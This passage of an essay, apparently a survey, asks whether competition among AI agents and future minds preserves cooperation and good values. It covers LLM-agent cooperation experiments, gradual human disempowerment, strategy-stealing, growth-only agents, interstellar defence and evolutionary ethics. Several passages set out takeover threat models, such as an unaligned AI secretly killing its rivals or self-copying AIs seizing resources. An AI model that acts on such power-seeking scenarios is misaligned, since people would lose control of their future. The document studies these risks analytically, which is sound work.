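The threshold of 0.5 depends on how much retaliation hurts. The 1 in the formula is what a defector gets each round once the victim starts to retaliate. If one player is strong enough to get 2.5 despite retaliation, w has to be at least 0.8. If it gets more than 3, no chance of meeting again is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile, and the stronger player does best by exploiting the weaker one forever.

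Another commenter thought that the way humans have treated other animals is a better guide to our future with AI than the way we have treated one another. A hen cannot retaliate against a farmer. Millidge notes that being more powerful than anybody else is very different from being more powerful than everybody else combined, so a coalition can still punish betrayal by someone stronger than any one of its members. But the members of a coalition need a reason to include the weak, and people have rarely included animals such as hens in theirs.

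Two exact copies that run the same deterministic program on the same information must make the same choice. They will get either 3 each or 1 each, so cooperating is better even if they never meet again. But copying could also help a cheat start again under a new name, which would lower q.

An AI that can copy itself may also have less need for others. Millidge argues that the pharaohs never conquered the world, even though every new province paid for more soldiers, because they had to rely on generals who might want the throne and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI could instead send copies of itself and stay in constant contact with them. A commenter who calls this "zombie dynamics" argues that an AI with more chips will run more copies to go after more resources, without needing friendship.

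When agents merge, they stop competing with each other. In one commenter's example, a mind that cares about paperclips absorbs a weaker one that cares about staples, and the result cares 99 per cent about paperclips and 1 per cent about staples. Both may prefer this to fighting. Millidge compares such mergers to the evolution of animals from single cells, and expects the new minds to have their own version of cancer, in which some parts start to reproduce for themselves and selection resumes inside the merged mind.

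He accepts that near-perfect monitoring would make many human values unnecessary, because those values exist to discourage cheating, and he thinks this might be good. But trust and loyalty could then stop being useful even as cooperation became almost complete.

### Cooperation without affection

Companies keep agreements, protect their reputations and form alliances. A commenter who welcomed this still said that a world containing only companies would be dead, which is much the same point Bostrom made about a world without consciousness. Cooperation among machines might also exclude human beings.

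A commenter raised another objection, which does not depend on consciousness, by distinguishing caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from helping them for some other benefit. People easily drop useful habits when circumstances change. Children stop asking their parents for lifts when they grow up, and someone who has used the same kind of calendar for five years may switch after a moment's thought. Similarly, an ally who is kind only out of habit is no more a friend than one who calculates every time, and will turn on you only a little later. On this view, a sufficiently capable AI could also work out when to explore or punish without feeling curious or angry.

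Natural selection produced genuine loyalty at least once, perhaps because our ancestors could not calculate well enough to do without it. Genuine loyalty may also have another advantage, since an ally who will not reconsider is safer to rely on. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds might be able to commit permanently to an alliance and prove it. That could make fixed loyalty more valuable than it is among people, who can lie about it, though the loyal mind would not need to feel anything.

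In what appears to be his reply to these comments, Millidge claims that competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution, but he denies that it always does. He still thinks cooperation is a likely result in many circumstances, but he allows that it might leave humans out and need not resemble the values we consider good.

### Art as a costly signal

Art is harder to explain as a form of cooperation. It takes time and energy, and Bostrom notes that our Pleistocene ancestors were already doing apparently useless things, so modern comfort cannot be the explanation. Art may be a costly signal, like a peacock's tail. Only a healthy bird can bear the burden of a large tail, so peahens that prefer large tails tend to choose healthy mates.

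The same reasoning applies to music, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reputation for ability brings a benefit of 10, and the effort of learning the flute subtracts 4 for an able person and 15 for a less able one. Only the able gain by learning, so good playing is reliable evidence of ability. Listeners gain by noticing it, so selection can favour an ear for music as well as the talent to play it.

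Bostrom gives three reasons for doubting that this would keep art alive. First, many displays in nature are for attracting mates, but uploads could reproduce by copying themselves. Second, advanced minds may have ways to prove their abilities that use fewer resources, which could also replace displays meant for allies and rivals. Lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive watches. If an auditor could inspect a mind and certify its ability at a cost of 1, the able flautist would gain 9 from the certificate and only 6 from the flute.

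Finally, a signal can require sacrifice without having any value in itself. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for prestige by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth, and young men show courage through gang violence. Future minds might advertise themselves in ways that give nobody pleasure.

Signalling also leaves out some of what people value in art, such as playing the piano alone at night with nobody to impress. The pleasure of playing may have evolved because it made people practise, but a mind that practised only when practice gave it an advantage would save the time people spend playing only for pleasure.

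### Selection among artificial agents

Researchers can now run selection on populations of agents built from large language models, the AI systems behind modern chatbots. These experiments test whether cooperative behaviour spreads, but they cannot show whether affection spreads.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested cooperation in groups of 12 agents. In each round, a donor could give some of its resources to a partner, who received twice that amount. Partners never met again, but donors could see part of how a recipient had treated others. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies. Over ten generations, average wealth rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, did not rise reliably among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, and fell slightly among GPT-4o agents.

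The starting point seemed to matter, as it does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent of their resources in the three Claude runs that became cooperative, and 44 and 47 per cent in the two that did not. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold. Selection may also not be the only cause of the cooperation, because new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read.

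In later experiments, models write strategies in advance instead of choosing each move as they play. For *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, following a design from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025). Programs then played these strategies against each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. A population of 12 agents evolved by copying its more successful members until only one of the three attitudes remained. The simulation ran 500 times for each condition.

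When the three attitudes were equally common at the start, cooperation won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. Over 1,000 rounds, other strategies had plenty of time to retaliate against aggressive ones. Cooperation did much worse when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and each move had a 10 per cent chance of being accidentally reversed. Aggression then took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs. It would have taken over in about 67 per cent by chance alone, so selection did little to help the cooperators.

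In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the test with four Chinese models. Cooperative strategies won most often in six of the twelve combinations, and neutral strategies won most often in the other six. With the standard prompt, aggressive strategies won between 1 and 9 per cent of the time. Neutral strategies cooperated almost perfectly with cooperative ones, so a neutral win was not a bad outcome.

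Large anonymous groups are much less favourable to cooperation. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models and told it to be either selfish or concerned for the group. Users tended to copy others who earned more. Their agents played in groups of either 4 or 64 and saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not punish a particular cheat. The table gives the results after 2,000 generations, with welfare on a scale from the worst possible total (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent).

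| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Sharing a limited resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In the public-good game, a player gives up 1 unit, which is doubled and divided equally among the group. The player gets back half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, who earn enough for others to copy them. Willis and colleagues think this selection between groups probably explains why cooperation lasted better in small groups.

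Who competes with whom also matters. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents evolved their instructions over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted, but its stability depended heavily on the network connecting the agents.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that population size can change which AI model selection favours. Six players started with 40 units each and had ten rounds to put a total of 120 into a shared pool. If they fell short, they risked losing everything they had left. Whoever contributes least at a table always does better than the others. When the whole population sat at one table, selection therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually paid its share for nine rounds and then skipped the last. At a 90 per cent risk of disaster, groups chosen by selection reached the target 47 per cent of the time, against 76 per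 cent for models chosen at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always paid exactly its fair share.

The same experiment illustrates how cooperating can differ from caring. Four of the five models contributed even when the risk of disaster was zero and their money could help nobody. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was also told that only its own payoff mattered, its average contribution in that case fell from 18 units to 0.3. Huynh and colleagues suggest that a cooperative act may be a default response to the prompt and not necessarily a sign of a stable preference.

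Such defaults might not survive selection. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared five language models with a simulation of selection among simple strategies. As the stakes rose, the language models became more cooperative on average, while the simulation increasingly favoured agents that always defected. The language models had not undergone selection in the game, so their cooperation is no evidence that competition would preserve it.

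Selection can also remove a useful trait that nobody is trying to remove. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had populations of 20 agents solve arithmetic problems, and replaced bankrupt agents with altered copies of the most profitable ones. The agents differed only in their instructions and knew nothing about the payment rules. When agents were fined for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. When they were charged for each token (a small piece of text) but not for mistakes, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent, because agents that saved money by writing less also reasoned less.

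In a control population without selection, accuracy rose to 67 per cent, possibly by chance, so rewriting the instructions does not by itself explain the fall. Play and art might be linked to fitness in the same indirect way. If playful minds are better at solving problems that pay, selection for problem-solving could preserve play without anyone valuing it. But if play mainly uses up computing time, a market that charges for that time could eliminate play without anyone intending to.

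## Can good values compete with growth for its own sake?

Someone who loves music but puts off listening until the competition is over may compete as well as anyone. If every good value could be postponed like this, selection would not remove good values. Carlsmith examined this hope in "Can goodness compete?", a talk he gave in San Francisco in July 2025. He left goodness mostly undefined and assumed that a good long-term future needs agents who care about good things and have the power to bring them about, though he acknowledged that this might be wrong.

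### Workers and the values they serve

Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. The three usually go together, since most people work at least partly for their own benefit, but they can be separated. In Carlsmith's example, you hire a guard to protect your children while they sleep. The guard does the labour, your love for your children directs it, and the children are what you value.

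He expects sufficiently advanced AI to outcompete human workers in almost every job. People who hope that customers will always want human priests and poets are assuming that those customers will be people who still have money. Keeping human labour central to the economy would require massive limits on competition, and he doubts that this is the right path in the long run.

Human values could still compete if AIs worked for the people who hold them. Carlsmith imagines that everyone has an AI assistant that earns money, fights wars and brings back resources for its owner to spend. He finds this picture strange and thinks it has many problems, but it shows how human values could keep their influence even after human workers no longer had any.

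Building an AI assistant that does what its owner wants may take extra time and money, which researchers call an alignment tax. Carlsmith sets this tax aside to look at a disadvantage that would remain even if engineers eliminated it. This disadvantage comes from acting on the values themselves. For example, a rule against lying can make it harder for an AI to compete with liars, however reliably the AI follows it.

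### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future without any AI setting out to seize it. States and companies have looked after people partly because they needed their labour. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens a say. AI would also help it influence what they believe, making it harder for them to organise. As AI made a growing share of economic decisions and produced a growing share of culture, each change would make the others harder to resist.

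Kulveit and colleagues think the loss would be permanent and could lead to extinction, because human flourishing takes a lot of resources. Making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rejects much of this argument but praises one point about selection. In the past, a culture that left its people starving or unable to work lost out to its neighbours. Once machines do the work, a culture can be terrible for people and still spread.

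Davidson mainly objects that the story either needs misaligned AI or ends with a few people holding all the power, which would be bad in a different way. The income that now goes to wages would go to the people who own the capital. If AIs earned wages, rapid copying might drive those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever remained. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would have strong reasons to agree on a way to stop it. If engineers solve alignment, Davidson guesses that everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He adds that letting well-aligned AI make decisions could be an improvement, because people can be selfish and incompetent.

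Kulveit replied that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it, and that formal power can become empty. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how the government spends them. Another commenter objected that the history of the monarchy looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what could happen to them.

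Kulveit has a better answer on culture, which is that it shapes what consumers want. Davidson expects rich consumers to be safe because producers will make what they want and people will copy those whose habits visibly do them good. But people could keep all their money and still gradually come to spend it on things they would now find worthless. Owning the capital would not prevent this value drift.

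Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks Kulveit and colleagues' account of a gradual loss of control leaves out resistance. In his view, they include feedback that makes the loss worse but none that would hold it back, so society slides towards disaster without a serious fight. He compares people's expectations about AI to a bank run, where a false belief that the bank will fail can make it fail. Fear of losing control might likewise provoke mass opposition long before anyone had lost it. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but the opposition could still fail, since strikes, for instance, work only while somebody needs the strikers' labour.

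David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, says that even AIs that faithfully represent each person might fail to solve important collective problems in people's favour. A defender of the paper gave a simple model of how this could happen. Two teams of people and AIs compete, and only the more powerful team survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B asks for the same but insists that its human members stay in charge. The defender predicts that Team A survives but its human members lose power.

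Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagrees. If B's AI is aligned, it can pursue power in exactly the same way as A's and let people decide at the end how to use it. Keeping them alive in the meantime is cheap, since he puts the cost of feeding everyone at about 1 per cent of world output. (A critic answered that keeping them as comfortable as they are today would take nearly all of current output, though a much smaller share of a much larger economy.)

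Greenblatt thinks B's main disadvantage comes earlier, when it has to make its AI trustworthy. Suppose B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from minus three months to plus three, and B stops for a month to work on alignment. B now wins the race only if it was more than a month ahead, a one in three chance. If the alignment work succeeds half the time, B's chance of winning with a trustworthy AI is one in six, compared with one in two if it had no alignment problem to solve. B faces this large disadvantage only once.

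### Races that everyone would like to stop

Two countries in an arms race are like Alexander's suburban parents, since a treaty binding both would leave them better off. Hanson's race to burn the cosmic commons is similar if the colonists want to use the resources for something other than speed. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such cases, because everyone wants a way out and better technology may help them make promises they can't break. They could still fail if they disagree over how to divide the gains from an agreement.

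Now suppose one of the countries loves weapons for their own sake. A treaty would take away something it wants and give it nothing in return, so its neighbour has to match it, give in or stop it by force. Carlsmith compares offering to cooperate with such a rival to offering to cooperate with a leopard. He thinks Alexander's essay does not separate this problem clearly enough from races that everyone dislikes. The difference matters because better coordination solves only the latter.

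### Copying a rival's methods

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) describes it as a plausible default that whatever an AI with alien goals might do to gain influence over the distant future, a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much. The hope that people with good values can put off acting on them without losing out to competitors rests on this assumption. The influence they gain would be flexible, so they could decide later how to use it, which matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run.

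The name "strategy-stealing" comes from mathematics. In some two-player games, an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a winning strategy in such a game, the first player could make any move and then use the same strategy. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

Christiano applies the idea to a world where an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of resources and people control the rest. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and each using its methods. By symmetry, the AI and each group can expect a hundredth of the future, so people together can expect 99 per cent. A minority can't always match a majority by copying its methods, since some of them, such as favouring those who share your values, work better for larger groups.

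The symmetry fails if people spend less on the contest. If the AI puts everything it has into gaining influence while people put in a tenth and spend the rest on living, the AI's share becomes

1 / (1 + 0.1 × 99) ≈ 9 per cent

The argument also assumes that nobody wins by violence. A commenter noted that an AI with 1 per cent of resources might be able to kill the other side if it kept its existence secret, and people who did not know they had an opponent could not retaliate.

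Carl Shulman makes the most detailed case that good values could keep up in space. He imagines one civilisation that wants to fill star systems with happy people and another that cares only about expanding. The first can send out probes that travel and reproduce as fast as its rival's, and start creating happy lives only after its probes have reached the most distant galaxies they can.

Carrying the instructions for this would barely slow a probe. It already has to store an enormous amount of information for navigation and construction, so Shulman estimates that the extra instructions might take up a billionth of its memory and slow it by a trillionth. By the time the rival has travelled 10 billion light years, the probe would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is much less than ordinary bad luck would set it back.

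Selection would also have less variation to act on than it has on Earth, because probes can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, so their goals need not mutate. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race to reach them must eventually end. Near the end, there is little reason to use more resources to go faster.

Hanson largely agreed, but said that such a plan takes much foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that patience is easier to program into a probe than to find in a person. Another reader worried that probes might suffer on the way, for example if running out of energy felt like starving. Shulman did not think this would change the result much, because probes would be mostly fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for minds.

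### When copying fails

Carlsmith's hardest case is agents that value only growth. He calls them "locusts", though he came to regret the name because it makes them sound like pests. Suppose an agent can burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. An agent that wants happy people, or even paperclips, will do this only if the extra speed gains it more than the galaxy was worth. A growth-only agent has no other use for the galaxy, so it will burn it for any gain in speed. Shulman's civilisation would burn some resources too, but it would stop when the extra speed gained it less than the resources were worth. The growth-only agent's advantage depends on how much speed it can gain by burning more than that, which nobody knows.

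Moral rules can be a handicap as well. An agent that refuses to lie, steal or break promises has fewer options than one that will do anything. Sometimes an agent can copy the winning method but would defeat its own purpose by doing so. If the most productive workforce consists of minds that suffer, someone who wants to prevent suffering loses something by using it, even if they make up for the harm later. Carlsmith applies the same worry to politics. Liberal societies have done well in the past century, and Millidge says the same of earlier ones, but this record covers only a small sample of the ways a society could be organised.

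People who care about vulnerable beings also have more to defend. Christiano points out that an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could threaten to release a plague, and people have no equally effective threat to make in return, although machines have weak points too. In an emergency, people might go into cold storage until the danger had passed. He thinks this could work but that most people would hate it. If an AI does whatever one man wants, an enemy might redirect it without killing anyone, by changing what he wants. He can protect himself from this only by cutting himself off from nearly everyone.

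Threats can also favour those who care less about the result. Suppose 99 per cent of agents want one thing and 1 per cent want another. The minority might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The majority can't make the same threat without risking what it is trying to protect. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is.

Keeping values steady also puts an agent at a disadvantage. An agent that cares what its successors value has to check each new generation, and may have to turn down faster designs that it can't be sure of, while an indifferent agent can let values change freely. The size of the disadvantage depends heavily on whether the loss happens once or continues. A group that loses 1 per cent of its resources once, and then grows as fast as its rival, stays 1 per cent behind. If checking slows its growth every year, even slightly, it keeps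 falling further behind, as the leisured type did against the hard workers. Greenblatt suspects that he and the defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* disagree mainly because he expects a one-time loss and the defender expects a permanent one.

An AI that obeys people may also repeat their mistakes. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, Wei Dai argued that if an AI respects its owner's poor judgement, it cannot copy a rival that plans brilliantly. Christiano replied that he meant an AI that gathers resources as cleverly as any rival and keeps its owner in control of them, not one that carries out its owner's business ideas. Dai still thought it unclear how one AI could both gather resources that cleverly and keep its owner in control.

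These failures do not always put good values at a disadvantage, because a cruel agent might also have rigid rules or something fragile to protect. When a questioner raised this, Carlsmith admitted that he was choosing the rival himself. It would be astonishing if no possible values had an advantage over ours, but the danger depends on which rivals actually appear.

However, a locust can appear without anyone designing it. Power and money are useful for almost any purpose, and agents that come to want them for their own sake may do slightly better than agents that want them for something else. A founder may start a company to cure a disease and end up caring mainly about the company's size. Carlsmith therefore expects steady pressure towards growth-only values, with many partial cases. Shulman's error-correcting probes could resist this pressure, but only if somebody chose good values for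 them before they left.

### How much does a small difference in speed matter?

Suppose two civilisations expand into separate halves of the sky, one of them 1 per cent faster than the other. The volume that each fills grows with the cube of the distance it has travelled. If both can defend what they settle, the faster one's share is

1.01³ / (1.01³ + 1) ≈ 50.7 per cent

Even a 10 per cent difference in speed would give it only about 57 per cent.

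Sharing a frontier changes this completely. Suppose the civilisations start 10 light years apart and race for the same stars in every direction. Ships can fly past a rival's territory, and whoever reaches a star first keeps it. The slower civilisation's best direction is directly away from its rival, where it has a head start of 10 light years. The faster one catches up at a distance s, where

s = (s + 10) / 1.01

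so s is 1,000 light years. All the stars that the slower civilisation can reach first lie within a sphere about 1,005 light years across. If the race continues for a billion light years in every direction, that is less than a billionth of a billionth of the total volume.

If one civilisation were faster by only a trillionth, as in Shulman's example, it would have to travel 10 trillion light years to catch up with the other. Neither could travel more than some billions of light years before the expansion of the universe carried the remaining galaxies out of reach, so the two would divide the reachable galaxies almost equally. Good values can therefore compete even on a shared frontier if they slow a civilisation very slightly, but not if they slow it by 1 per cent.

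### Would defence be easier than attack?

These calculations assume that settlers can hold what they reach. Nobody has fought a war between stars, so we have only arguments from physics. In the online discussion of Carlsmith's talk, Greenblatt gave about an 80 per cent chance that defence would be easier than attack. Targets in space are far apart and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources, so whoever arrives first could defend them with a small part of their own resources unless an attacker sent far more.

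He also gave reasons for doubt. The most efficient structures might be too large to dodge an attack, and defence without them would take many more resources. An attacker might be able to make stars explode. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 40 per cent chance that some agent could trigger something like vacuum decay, a change in empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything in its path. He counts this as a separate danger because the attacker would gain no territory from it.

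According to PulseAugur's *Intergalactic war theory suggests defense dominance, shaping cosmic future*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast also concludes that defenders would win wars between galaxies, so whoever settled a galaxy first would keep it. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an anonymous critique of a similar argument, rejects several of that argument's steps but accepts that its conclusion is probably right.

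Distance helps to explain why. A projectile launched from one light-hour away at 90 per cent of the speed of light arrives after 4,000 seconds. Light from the launch takes 3,600 seconds, so the defender has at most 400 seconds' warning. For the same projectile launched from a galaxy 2.5 million light years away, the defender could have nearly 280,000 years' warning. The attacker's aim would also rely on information more than five million years old by the time of impact. These delays give a defender who can move a large advantage between galaxies, but little within one planetary system.

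### How bad would a world of growth-only agents be?

Carlsmith warns against imagining growth-only agents as mindless slime, since they would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, and would probably have to keep getting more intelligent to beat intelligent rivals. The usual reason for pessimism is that two things that tend to go together can stop doing so when somebody pursues only one of them. For example, schools that teach well tend to get good exam results, but a school that cares only about results will eventually find ways to raise them without teaching anything. Whatever we value would be safe in a growth-only world only if it were linked to power much more closely than good teaching is linked to exam results.

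Consciousness might survive competition among agents that pursue growth for its own sake. If any mind that can represent itself and its surroundings is conscious, these agents would be too, but if consciousness depends on some particular feature of animal brains, competition could remove it. Carlsmith thinks this is an open question. Even if the agents were conscious, their experiences might not be good.

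He is less hopeful about pleasure. Perhaps pleasure is closely tied to getting what you want, and growth-only agents would sometimes get what they want. But in Hanson's model, nearly all the seeds that set out at the front are lost. If those seeds could feel anything, far more of them would experience failure than success. Growth-only agents would also still fight wars.

Carlsmith's reactions to missiles and factories suggest that beauty is more than good function, though some people think the two are the same. A running gazelle seems to fit their view, but missiles are also built to work well, and he does not find them very beautiful. He finds factories only slightly better. A world devoted only to growth might contain plenty of elegant engineering, but it is hard to see why it would contain songs.

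Agents who need each other may well keep their agreements, but Carlsmith doubts that this would amount to kindness, given how people treat the weak. One questioner pointed out that markets are competitive too, and reward firms for giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever can pay, so an unconscious agent that wants paperclips could trade very successfully with another that wants staples.

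A growth-only world might do best on variety. A universe full of paperclips seems so bleak partly because it is repetitive. Unending competition could instead produce the varied ecosystem that Millidge expects, which would be more interesting to observe, though there might be no one to observe it.

The agents might also have valuable things we have never thought of. Carlsmith accepts this but doubts we should count on it, because any specific good thing is unlikely to turn up by accident. He compares a growth-only world to wild nature, which some people love and others find horrifying. He thinks such a world could easily be bad enough that nobody should simply let competition run. He also thinks the best futures would, at a minimum, limit growth-only values, despite the dangers of giving anyone the power to do so.

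Greenblatt questioned how much such a future would lose. Agents with good values can keep what they settle if defence is easier than attack, but otherwise growth-only agents may take nearly everything. He thinks defence is about 80 per cent likely to be easier, so he estimated that doing nothing about growth-only agents might reduce the expected value of the future by about 20 per cent.

The estimate is simple enough to vary. Let s be the share of space that growth-only agents settle first when defence is easy, and let g be the value of their world as a fraction of the value of a good one. The expected loss is then

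(0.2 + 0.8s) × (1 − g)

Greenblatt's figure follows if both s and g are close to zero. If growth-only agents settled a tenth of space first, the loss would be 28 per cent. That loss would fall to 14 per cent if their world were half as good as ours could be, and rise to 42 per cent if it contained so much suffering that g was minus 0.5. Greenblatt wants serious safeguards if defence proves hard, and until we know whether it is.

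## Is evolution a means to valued things, or the measure of them?

Greenblatt's estimate depends on g, the value of a growth-only world compared with a good one. Estimating g means judging the winners by some standard other than winning. Someone who thinks evolution itself is the measure of value would reject any such standard. For them g is 1 whoever wins, so the expected loss is zero and there is nothing to guard against.

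Few people hold that view without qualification, but milder versions are common. The alternative is to treat evolution as a means, like a factory we keep open for its products.

### Two arguments

The means argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection has no purposes. It keeps whatever leaves more copies.
2. People have purposes, and they care about some things, such as love, art and creativity, for their own sake.
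3. A process without purposes is worth having only for what it adds to the things that are worth having for their own sake.
4. So competition is worth having only for what it yields, and we have a reason to restrain it when it destroys more than it yields.

An opponent should attack step 3. Some people like competition itself, or love a forest more because nobody manages it. A defender can reply that wildness is one more thing people care about, to be weighed against the rest. The argument also doesn't settle how much competition we should want. Hanson could accept all four steps and still oppose Alexander, because he thinks competition has produced most of what he likes.

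The measure argument is:

1. Every value we have came from selection, on genes or on customs.
2. Nothing else gives those values any authority.
3. Selection continues, and its later results have survived more tests than its earlier ones.
4. If a single process gives values all their authority, its later results are a better guide than its earlier ones.
5. So whatever selection goes on to produce is a better guide to value than what we happen to care about now.

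Step 1 is too strong, since chance and deliberate reflection have also shaped what people value, but a weaker version could be enough for the argument. Steps 3 and 4 have a more serious problem. A rumour that has passed through a thousand people has survived more tests than one that has passed through ten, but each test was whether somebody wanted to repeat it, so the later version is catchier and probably less accurate. Later scientific theories tend to be more accurate than earlier ones because scientists discard theories that make false predictions. Natural selection removes variants that leave too few copies, so its later results are a better guide to what spreads. To conclude that they are also a better guide to what is good, the argument needs a link between spreading and being good.

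### From "more evolved" to "better"

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, in *The Data of Ethics* (1879), tried to supply that link. He ranked conduct by how well it sustains life. A microscopic animal that swims at random until something eats it is near the bottom of his scale. Animals that find food reliably and those that raise their young rank higher. People who live long, full lives without preventing others from doing the same are at the top. Spencer thought this ranking matched what we already call good. He also expected societies to become less warlike and more industrial, with cooperation and mutual aid replacing injury.

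The philosopher G. E. Moore objected in 1903 that all this shows only that some kinds of conduct are more evolved than others. Spencer still needs a reason to call the more evolved kinds better. If he treats "more evolved" and "better" as meaning the same thing, he commits what Moore called the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of defining goodness as some natural property. Moore's test for such a definition is whether a sensible question remains. Nobody needs to ask whether a bachelor is unmarried, but we can sensibly ask whether highly evolved conduct is good, and people might disagree about the answer.

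Moore noticed that Spencer sometimes seems to hold instead that conduct is good because it gives pleasure. Evolution is then a useful indicator of goodness only if more evolved conduct is always more pleasant on the whole, which Moore thought would be extremely hard to prove. Many early farmers in Europe had poor health even though their societies were larger and more elaborate than the foragers', which is a problem for the claim.

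Ten years before Moore, the biologist T. H. Huxley had attacked the same step in a lecture, *Evolution and Ethics* (1893). Huxley was Darwin's most famous defender and accepted the biology. He blamed the mistake on the word "fittest", which suggests "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled again, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red, though the cold would not have made them any better.

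Huxley added that a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does, because evolution produced the impulses of both. Evolution can explain how we came to have good and bad tendencies, but it gives us no new reason to prefer the good ones. He concluded that moral progress depends on opposing the struggle for existence, not on imitating it. This is consistent with the fact, which Huxley recognized, that the people opposing the struggle are themselves products of evolution. Products of a process can work against it, as people do when they use contraception.

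Bostrom imagines a plague that kills every mammal. The pathogens would have proved fitter than the mammals, but that would not make the outcome good. He thinks few people would openly argue that fitter agents deserve the world's resources, but he suspects that deference to a "natural order", or the idea that might makes right, influences some of the others. The example works just as well if the pathogen goes on living harmlessly in birds, which answers the objection that it isn't really fitter if it dies out with its hosts.

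The plague example refutes anyone who equates being good with being fit. Spencer escapes this objection because he would say that a pathogen's conduct is hardly evolved at all. But he then has to rank the loser above the winner, which he can do only because he cares about long, full lives as well as about who survives.

Bostrom also observes that how a society is set up partly determines who counts as strong in it. A parliament deciding whether to enforce contracts is choosing whether honest traders or thugs will do well, so advice to favour whoever wins cannot help it decide.

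### Where a value came from

A father may learn that parental love spread because parents who felt it left more surviving children. This explains why humans love their young, but it gives him no reason to love his daughter less, or to love her only as far as it helps his genes. If selection began to favour neglectful fathers, that would not give him a reason to neglect her either.

The origin of a value can still be evidence about whether to trust it. If a woman learns that she distrusts strangers because distrust helped her ancestors survive tribal wars, she should check whether the strangers she meets are dangerous. The philosopher Sharon Street raised a general version of this problem in 2006. If moral truths don't depend on what anyone cares about, and selection shaped our moral judgements independently of those truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two matched. Street concludes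 that values depend on the attitudes of creatures that value things.

Neither possibility supports the argument that evolution is the measure of value. If Street is right, values get their authority from the creatures that hold them, and selection only explains how those creatures came to exist. If she is wrong and the coincidence is a real worry, it applies as much to the values selection will produce in the next thousand years as to those it produced in the last hundred thousand, so coming from selection can't count against our values but in favor of our descendants'.

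Naturalism is the view that goodness is part of the natural world. Its best reply to Moore is that he tested the meanings of words when he should have looked at the facts. Water is made of hydrogen and oxygen, but before modern chemistry people could sensibly ask whether it was. Goodness might also turn out to be a natural property, even though "good" and the name of that property differ in meaning. Most philosophers accept that Moore's test cannot rule this out.

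But chemists had evidence that water is H2O, because this composition explains how water behaves. A follower of Spencer would have to show that being more evolved explains what we recognise as good, and Huxley's lichens and the poor health of the early farmers count against that. A naturalist does better to identify goodness with some other property, such as the flourishing of creatures whose lives can go well or badly. Evolution then helps us find out what is good for us, because it explains why human beings need sleep and friends, but this gives us no reason to welcome successors who need neither.

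### Nick Land's case against orthogonality

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The usual illustration is an enormously intelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Land rejects the thesis. He thinks selection pushes minds towards one particular goal, and that this is the goal worth having.

Land begins with the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AIs with very different goals would pursue many of the same means. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to cure cancer would both try to stay in existence, gather resources and become more efficient. Omohundro treated these drives as means, but Land claims they are the only real ends. He argues that nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating something that began as a means. Hunger, for example,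 keeps animals alive by making them eat, and humans have turned eating into cuisine. Carlsmith's founder, who came to care more about the company than the cure, fits Land's account of how values are made, but Carlsmith sees the change as a danger.

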